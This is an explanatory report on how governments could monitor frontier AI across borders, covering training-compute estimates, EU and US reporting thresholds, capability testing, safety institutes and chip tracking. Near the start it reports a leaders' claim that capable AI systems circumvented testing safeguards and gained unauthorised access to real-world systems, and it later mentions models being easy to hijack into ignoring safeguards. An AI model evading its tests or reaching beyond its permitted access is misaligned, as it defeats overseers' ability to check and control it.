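# Monitoring Computing Power and AI Capabilities Across Borders

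## What governments would monitor, and why

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and people in nearly every country use them. Many governments therefore have to deal with the effects of a technology whose development they cannot see. From outside, they can monitor the computing power, or "compute", used to build and run the models, and what the finished models can do.

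Heads of government now ask for this information openly. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published on 21 September 2026, leaders from some twenty countries wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Rivalry between states is another reason. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, describes a risk of an AI arms race and says that a trusted common source of information about AI capacities could lower the tension.

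### Making and running a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes data, algorithms and compute as the three technical ingredients of an AI model. Engineers first design a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters or "weights". They then train it on enormous amounts of text, images and other material. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the network's predictions. In the largest cases, this takes months. Engineers then run further rounds of training, some using human feedback, to make the model more useful and better behaved.

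All of this is arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a decimal point. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives figures of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for its successor GPT-4, ten thousand times as much. Ordinary computers would take too long to do this much arithmetic, so developers use AI chips, specialised processors that grew out of the graphics cards researchers began to use for neural networks around 2010. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres that use a lot of electricity.

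Running the finished model is called inference. Each answer takes a tiny amount of computation compared with the training run, but the developer can run many copies at once to serve a very large number of users.

These steps can happen in different countries. American firms design most of the leading chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN board, and a single Dutch company builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Companies build data centres wherever there is land and power. According to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026), Australia hosts 160 data centres, with 90 more in development, but has no frontier model of its own. A developer can also rent capacity abroad, which the UN board lists as a way around controls that depend on where the hardware is. Users need only an internet connection, or enough compute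 to run their own copy if the developer has published the weights (an "open-weight" model). A government may therefore not know what runs on the chips in its territory, or may have millions of citizens using a model that none of its officials has examined.

### From measurement to decision

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing this continually to detect changes. A government can monitor AI without having a rule to enforce. For example, it can track chip purchases or test scores simply to avoid surprises.

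Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a declaration is true or whether someone is keeping an agreed rule. The UN board adds the condition that the check must not compromise the AI system's security or expose the developer's proprietary information, which makes verification much harder. A threat assessment is a reasoned judgement of who could cause what harm, how likely it is and how soon it could happen. A licence is official permission that a firm needs to train or release a model, or to export or import models or AI chips.

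In a hypothetical case, a company based in country A rents a data centre in country B for three months. The operator knows how many chips the company used and for how long, and B's law requires it to report large jobs. An inspector compares the report with the site's electricity records, and they match. The figures suggest that the model is bigger than any the company has built before, so a team of evaluators asks to test it and finds that it can break into some corporate networks with little human help. Analysts then use other information to judge which criminal groups or governments would want such a tool, whether they could get it, and whether the networks' owners could fix the weaknesses first. They send their assessment to an official who must decide on a licence application, perhaps for the model's release or the company's next shipment of chips.

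An error early in this chain can carry through to the end, so that a wrong chip count reaches a minister as a confident claim about a foreign power. Whittlestone and Clark worried more that a government might fund a measurement body that has no link to the right departments and produces information that nobody needs for a decision. They recommended starting with small pilot projects, each designed to answer a question that somebody in government already has.

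Governments already impose some controls, such as restrictions on exports of advanced chips, but licensing training is still a proposal. In the scheme the UN board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check that notice before granting access to the chips. Belfield goes further and imagines regulators approving particular training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

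### Why compute is attractive, and what it leaves out

Computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which are files that people can copy and send across a border without anyone noticing. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place or a few places, along with buildings, cooling and power lines, all of which are hard to hide. Governments can also calculate how much computing power a run uses from the number of chips, their speed and how many days they run. And because chips are physical, a supplier can withhold them from a buyer in response to what monitoring finds.

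Few firms supply AI chips. According to Belfield, many steps in their production have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear exports. Belfield also estimates that governments would need to watch only five to ten AI developers.

Compute is also visible earlier than capabilities, because someone has to assemble the chips before training can begin. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after they have released it. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments track where large amounts of compute were in use, as an early warning of who was likely to produce highly capable systems. Some later rules follow the same logic and attach duties to any model whose training compute passes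 a set threshold.

The compute count hints at a model's capability, but it can mislead. Sastry and colleagues, who make the fullest case for using compute in this way, say that compute alone does not determine what a model can do. They note that researchers invented the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with about as much data and compute as had been available before, so the gain came from a better idea. Small specialised systems can also achieve impressive results in narrow fields, including some dangerous ones, with a fraction of the compute used for frontier models. Two training runs of equal size may produce models of quite different ability because one team had better data. As algorithms improve, a given amount of compute also yields more capability each year, so an amount that seemed reassuring one year may not be reassuring the next.

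The approach depends on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's general performance reliably rises when it is trained on more compute and more data. Belfield acknowledges that this is an assumption. The case for monitoring compute would weaken considerably if the pattern failed, or if developers learned to spread training over many scattered sites. While the pattern holds, compute is a fair guide to who *could* be at the frontier, but it reveals little about whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon.

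States may also dislike being monitored. The UN board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because even basic facts about a data centre, such as its location and capacity, might reveal strategically valuable information.

### Capability tests need access

Finding out what a model can do currently requires running it in a capability evaluation, a structured test in which evaluators give the model tasks, including dangerous ones, and record how well it does. An expert might in principle identify a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, but the UN board judges current techniques for understanding the inner workings of models inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party.

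How much governments can learn about a model depends on their access to it. Anyone with the hardware can test a copy of an open-weight model, wherever its developer is. If a company sells a model as a service, a government can at least buy an account. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments should analyse what was commercially available and should not seek more access to corporate information than a standard customer could expect.

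That was reasonable for the problems they mostly had in mind. They partly modelled their approach on the work of the US standards agency NIST, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. But a customer account doesn't help decide whether a company should release a model, because there are no customers before release. Belfield expects outside testers to need special access arranged with the developer, and perhaps the model's weights. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call also want companies to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks", but they don't define how much is sufficient.

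A developer that grants access can also limit it, and one in another country may refuse it. Komaitis (2026) warns in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that governments risk depending on the companies they are trying to regulate for the evidence they need to regulate them. Monitoring compute partly avoids this problem, because a government can learn something about a developer's compute from suppliers, landlords and power companies without asking the developer.

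### What a safety institute does

AI safety institutes carry out most of this testing. These are government-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI, whatever their current official names. Their staff can test a frontier model and explain the results to officials who cannot run the tests themselves.

A national AI safety institute usually has no power to compel anyone. Australia, for example, announced its institute in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years. The Lowy Institute's article describes the Australian institute as an advisory body with no AI-specific regulation behind it and no explicit mandate to verify anything. The Australian institute gets its access by agreement. Under a memorandum with the Australian government, the American developer Anthropic has committed to joint safety evaluations with the institute, together with the institute's counterparts in the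 United States, Britain and Japan.

A regulator, by contrast, applies the law. It can demand documents, forbid a release or impose a penalty, and a company can challenge its decisions in court. In Belfield's scheme, the institute tests the model, and the regulator then uses the results to decide whether the company may deploy it. The distinction is less clear in the European Union, whose AI Office belongs to the institutes' international network and also helps enforce the EU's AI Act.

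An intelligence agency collects what others are trying to hide and keeps most of what it finds secret. It may be the only part of government able to learn anything about a closed model that a rival state is developing in private, since an institute can examine only what a developer hands over, sells or publishes. But an agency that obtains a foreign model, or a document about one, needs people who can judge the model's capabilities, and many of those people are likely to work at an institute. Whittlestone and Clark expected some security monitoring to rely on classified data or confidential exchanges with industry, but they did not say how such material should reach the people doing the open measurement.

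No such institutes existed when Whittlestone and Clark wrote. Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Clark had just helped to found Anthropic. They argued that governments learned about AI too slowly because they relied on convening experts now and then, even though the field was already producing plenty of data through standard tests, published papers and researchers' reports of how much compute they had used. They wanted governments to collect this data continuously and to do the core of the work themselves. Otherwise, they predicted, private interests would fund measurement schemes to suit themselves, and surprised legislators would write hurried laws.

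Britain founded the first institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same week. Others followed, and the institutes later formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They took up the part of the 2021 proposal about building technical skill inside government, but their focus was different. Whittlestone and Clark had written at length about bias, facial recognition and the spread of AI through the economy, with security as one concern among several. Belfield, writing three years later, traces the new arrangements to governments' fears that coming models would help people make cyber-weapons or even biological weapons. Those fears also explain why the institutes sought early access to models, which Whittlestone and Clark had said they were not seeking.

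### No international regime

As of early December 2026, there is no comprehensive international regime for monitoring frontier AI. No body has the authority to count the world's AI chips, inspect its data centres or test every frontier model.

The September call is evidence of the gap, because it asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could enable verification. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch government published the text. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to Komaitis, but signing does not commit them to open data centres to inspectors.

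The UN has two newer bodies, a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue to build agreement between countries, but neither carries out inspections. The dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries to Geneva in July 2026. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that the recent political attention was unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. He said the first chance to strengthen the two bodies would come in 2027 or 2028. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported that 29 countries also signed a treaty in July to establish that organization in Shanghai. With 29 members, it would leave out most states.

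The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have made no arrangement to check each other's models. The United States still relies on its developers to regulate themselves through internal controls and independent audits, under a commitment reported on 30 September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) was still exploring the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries on verification. Technology is probably not the main obstacle. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build the equipment.

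## Measuring training compute and setting reporting thresholds

An analyst can calculate a model's training compute from the machines that trained it, or from the model's size and the amount of training data. Many frontier developers keep these last two figures secret. Legal duties in the European Union and several American states now depend on how much compute was used to train a model.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

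The model-based calculation is a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

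The formula uses active parameters because many recent models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 4 × 10¹² parameters but uses only a tenth of them for any one token, an analyst who enters the total will overestimate the compute tenfold. The formula also omits some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, so it underestimates the compute for training on very long documents.

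The machine-based calculation is:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. In one example, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

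Suppose a developer trains a much larger model, with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters, on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. The model-based formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A developer with 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gets 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. A training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days. An analyst who had good information about the chips but knew nothing about the model could get the same total by multiplying the chips' combined speed at that utilisation by the length of the run.

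Good information is rare, though. The table varies one input at a time, over illustrative ranges, and keeps the others as in the example.

| Input | Range | Resulting compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 2 × 10¹¹ to 8 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training tokens | 1 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Number of chips | 15,000 to 25,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
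| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Days spent on this run | 35 to 52 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Peak speed | 1 × 10¹⁵ or 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ or 7.2 × 10²⁵ |

Peak speed is uncertain even when the analyst knows the exact chip, because an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Under the Commission's guidelines, an operation counts the same at any precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can reach a threshold in about half the time.

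Because the inputs are multiplied together, so are their errors. The estimate would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the analyst's figures for chips, speed, utilisation and time were all 25% too low, and 8.8 × 10²⁵ if they were all 25% too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of around 50%. The whole range lies above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below the American thresholds of 10²⁶. Rough measurements are often good enough when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, and precision matters mainly for runs close to one of them. The Commission allows developers a margin of 30%, so a run declared at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could actually have used 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold.

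### What crossing a threshold triggers

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires of the developer | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Report training runs, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
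| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents; if revenue exceeds $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Make disclosures and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

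Of the thresholds in this table, only the EU's currently requires developers to report their compute figure to a government. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips well before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts. In the worked example, the cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on day 15, but the developer would have known this from its plans and should already have reported it. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the company calculated it.

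A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but it bears the burden of proof. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and its argument can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. If it fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026, fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

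The EU's reporting duty is unusually useful to a government trying to learn about AI development abroad, because it applies to American and Chinese companies as well as European ones. But it only covers companies that plan to sell in Europe, so a developer that builds a model for its own government and never offers it on the EU market does not have to report it.

The American order of 2023 was more directly about national security. It required companies to notify the government of frontier training runs, large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers. Belfield describes these requirements as a way to stop an unauthorised run from going undetected. The order also set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not replaced its reporting duties.

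California adopted the number but requires different information. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" when it releases a frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. The report doesn't have to include the compute total, and the developer doesn't have to tell the state that a training run has started. The largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. Officials could learn about a dangerous system from these summaries before its release, but they would have to rely on the developer's account of how much compute it had used.

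The New York law has changed since the governor signed it in December 2025. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an original definition that required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. A separate clause covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs if the compute cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost floor and the separate clause and adopted California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records.

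The state thresholds may not last. An executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a light national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A House draft in June would suspend such laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress has enacted neither draft.

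### What goes into the count

The worked example covered a single training run that went as planned. Real development also involves experiments, restarts and many later rounds of training, and the total compute depends on which of these the law counts.

Under the European Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. An outsider who applies 6ND only to the first stage of training will miss both. If the developer in the example used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the first stage, the total would be 7.2 × 10²⁵, twice the outsider's estimate.

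The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has generated, counts unless the data is publicly accessible. The developer must include the compute for data it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so if the example model generated 5 × 10¹² tokens for its own later training, that would add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 11%.

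Developers can mostly exclude failed runs from the compute total. They can leave out experiments that improve the model only through what the engineers learned from them, and this exemption seems to cover a run that the developer abandons and never uses again. They can also leave out safety tests and the training of any auxiliary model that scores the main model's answers. But if engineers restart a crashed run from a saved copy, the compute used to produce that copy should count, because the finished model is built on it.

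The legal total can therefore be much smaller than the computing a foreign analyst might observe. Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that final training runs used only a minority of OpenAI's research compute. An analyst who saw a whole cluster running for a year and assumed it was training one model would greatly overestimate that model's training compute. A developer could also truthfully declare a modest total even though its data centre was busy all year.

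California's shorter definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", but it doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs. A developer could therefore calculate different totals for the same model under California's law and the AI Act. California also counts integer operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones. The Act's coverage could be disputed if developers began to train models with integer arithmetic.

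Both laws also have to deal with companies that modify somebody else's model. The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model, before or after release, as part of the same model, so its total training compute can pass the threshold months after the product goes on sale. Another company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a new model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it must instead use a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it can face a stricter limit than a company that knows the figure.

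California's law covers developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so it appears not to cover a small firm that fine-tunes a frontier model.

The European Commission acknowledges that very few modifications use anywhere near a third of the original model's training compute. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques for improving finished models, such as fine-tuning and giving them tools. Most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning it examined typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The one-third rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it will miss most of the modifications that make a model more dangerous.

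### The weakening link between compute and capability

A threshold works as a warning only if models above it are generally more capable than models below it. Three developments weaken this relationship.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) analysed more than 200 language-model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If that trend has continued, a developer in December 2026 could match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 using about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The confidence interval gives a range of 7 × 10²² to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the newer model would be well below the threshold even at the slowest rate in the interval.

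That extrapolation may overstate progress for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested individual innovations and found that much of the gain came from the switch to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. It concluded that progress for small models was far slower than researchers had assumed. If so, better algorithms most benefit the developers who already use the most compute, and fewer dangerous models will fall below the threshold than a uniform halving implies.

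Compute is also getting cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that the cost of training a 10²⁶-operation model will fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Under the original wording of New York's law, a developer training such a model in 2029 could have been exempt because the run cost too little.

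Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, passes on abilities without repeating the work that created them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an example. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on examples written mostly by its own much larger reasoning model, R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition at the first attempt, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved only 47%.

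DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's model on about 800,000 examples. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each and the model went through them twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Alibaba would have needed to train the original. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private examples, but exempts the compute used to train the model that generated them. A developer could therefore, in principle, train a very large model, keep it unreleased and sell a distilled copy with a declared total far below 10²⁵ FLOP. The clause that New York dropped was aimed at models of this kind.

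Heavier use of inference has a similar effect after training. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and their scores improve when they can work for longer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares a small model using extra inference with a model 14 times larger, given the same total compute. The small model could outperform the larger one on mathematics problems where it already had some chance of success. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped little and additional training was a better use of compute. Users also often decide how much inference to buy. A model that seems harmless when an evaluator spends a dollar on each task may be more worrying when a foreign intelligence service spends a thousand, yet its training compute is the same in both cases.

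In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how states could check one another's compliance, using a limit on training compute as a proxy for danger. They warn that international rules may later have to cover inference and the stages after initial training instead. They also list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification, since a state would need fewer chips each year to violate the spirit of an agreement.

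### Is a threshold still a useful first filter?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments' thresholds, as designed, would probably fail to reduce risk. She also argued that nobody had given a good scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. She noted that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token much more reliably than they predict specific abilities, such as helping somebody make a weapon.

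Hooker also pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which beat Falcon 180B even though Falcon had more than 20 times as many parameters. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the difference in size suggests, because Llama trained on far more data. By the 6ND formula, Falcon used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10²³, so Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. Better data and methods still had to make up for that difference.

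In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) compared compute with other possible triggers by asking whether each tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to evade, can be known before training and can be checked by outsiders. They acknowledged that compute is a crude measure but found that no other measure did as well overall. They recommended using a compute threshold only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Officials would then use evaluations and other evidence to decide what precautions a model needs.

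The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Heim and Koessler don't believe that every model below the threshold is safe, and Hooker offers ways to improve thresholds as well as reasons to distrust them. A threshold should be judged mainly by the consequences of its errors. If it covers a harmless model, a company with a very large computing budget has the small burden of estimating training compute, running some tests and writing to a regulator. If it misses a dangerous model, the harm could be enormous, so a threshold is safe as a first filter only if there is another way to catch that model.

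The EU Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California's SB 53 has no equivalent provision. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, but left the matter to later legislation. Hooker's criticism therefore applies much more strongly to California's law than to the EU's.

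Outside analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that, as of October 2025, only a few models exceeded California's threshold of 10²⁶, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Other large developers were likely to follow soon. Training compute does not measure how well a developer has secured its model. DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, but tests by the US government's AI institute had found them far easier to hijack or persuade to ignore their safeguards than comparable American models.

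The EU has had the opposite problem. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had already reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had backed a revision. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but the law still set the threshold at 10²⁵ in September.

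Critics can call the same threshold too low or too high because governments want it for different purposes, and no single number can serve them all for long. A government that wants to examine only the most advanced models has to keep raising the threshold, because frontier developers keep using more compute, while one that wants to catch every model able to help with, say, a biological attack has to keep lowering it, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute such a model needs.

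A threshold that moves with the frontier would serve the first purpose. Hooker suggested setting it relative to other models instead of fixing a number, for example to cover the top few per cent of models released in a given period. Belfield also expected thresholds to rise over time, and described training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as possible by 2030. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would then be 2 × 10²⁸, two thousand times the EU's current number, and would exempt models far more capable than any that existed when the EU set its threshold. Setting a moving threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which a rival may be hiding. Developers need to know which rules apply before they start training, so officials would have to publish a number in advance and keep it fixed for perhaps a year.

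The EU's rules already do this to a small extent. They define "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says it doesn't regard this level as fixed. As the frontier advances, the developer of a model just over 10²⁵ FLOP should find it easier to win an exemption. But each developer has to apply for one, and the Commission has to judge every application.

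Other criteria could make up for some of what compute misses. Test scores are closer to what governments care about, and the AI Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks. But scores aren't available before training, and a developer that wanted to stay below a limit could train or present a model to do badly. Revenue is easy to check and protects small firms, though California's $500 million test leaves a well-funded company with no product yet in the lighter tier. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than individual models, because technical criteria go out of date quickly. This would cover the hidden parent of a distilled model, since the whole company would be supervised. It would help less with a new developer that nobody had identified, because a sudden order of chips may still be the first visible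 sign of one.

The most defensible arrangement is probably to set a fixed, fairly low compute threshold that triggers only a notice, use evaluations to decide on any heavier requirements, and let officials review any model below the threshold that looks dangerous. Because the notice would place little burden on developers, officials could keep the threshold unchanged as algorithms improved, or even lower it. California will have to consider such choices soon, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must take into account whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. Any change to the threshold will then need a new law.

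## Counting chips and finding data centres

An outsider checking a developer's declared training compute has to start with the developer's chips. Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips, but each chip passes through several companies on its way into a data centre, and most of those companies keep records.

### The records a chip leaves

Factories print chips on silicon wafers, and other plants cut the chips out and package them with memory. The output of these plants limits how many AI chips can be made. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* uses this limit to check estimates of chip sales. It calculates how many wafers, packages and memory units the estimated sales would have required, and compares the results with industry estimates of supply.

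A chip's designer, such as Nvidia, records the first sale but may not know the final owner. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip tracking at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says a chip's usual route may include a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling.

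When a server crosses a border, customs offices on both sides should record it, so analysts can look for mismatches. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Some of the gap may be innocent, because two customs offices can file the same goods under different categories or countries. Investigators can use the gap to decide where to look, but not to identify individual chips.

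| Step | Who has the record | What it shows | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production | Chip factories, packaging plants, memory makers | How many chips the industry could have made | Who received them |
| Sale | Chip designer | Model, quantity and first buyer | Later buyers |
| Export | Customs and licensing offices | Value and declared destination | The exact chips inside a server; onward shipment |
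| Resale | Distributors and resellers | The next buyer | Sales that a dealer doesn't record |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Serial numbers and site | Chips in storage; later moves |
| Rental | Cloud provider | Customer, chip type and hours used | The customer's use of other providers |

### Joining the records in a registry

A chip registry would combine these records in one database, with an entry for each chip listing its serial number, model, owner and location. The seller and buyer would both report each sale, much as they do for a car, and the owner would report moving or scrapping the chip. Officials could then compare what a company had bought with what inspectors found on its premises.

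Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how useful this comparison can be. Bloomberg's reporters found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving 50,000 unexplained. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and the missing chips are not necessarily in China. A registry would have shown the gap without a journalistic investigation.

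Registries for AI chips are still only proposals. The most advanced proposal is in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, the bill would let the Commerce Department verify who owns exported chips and record each chip's current location and end user.

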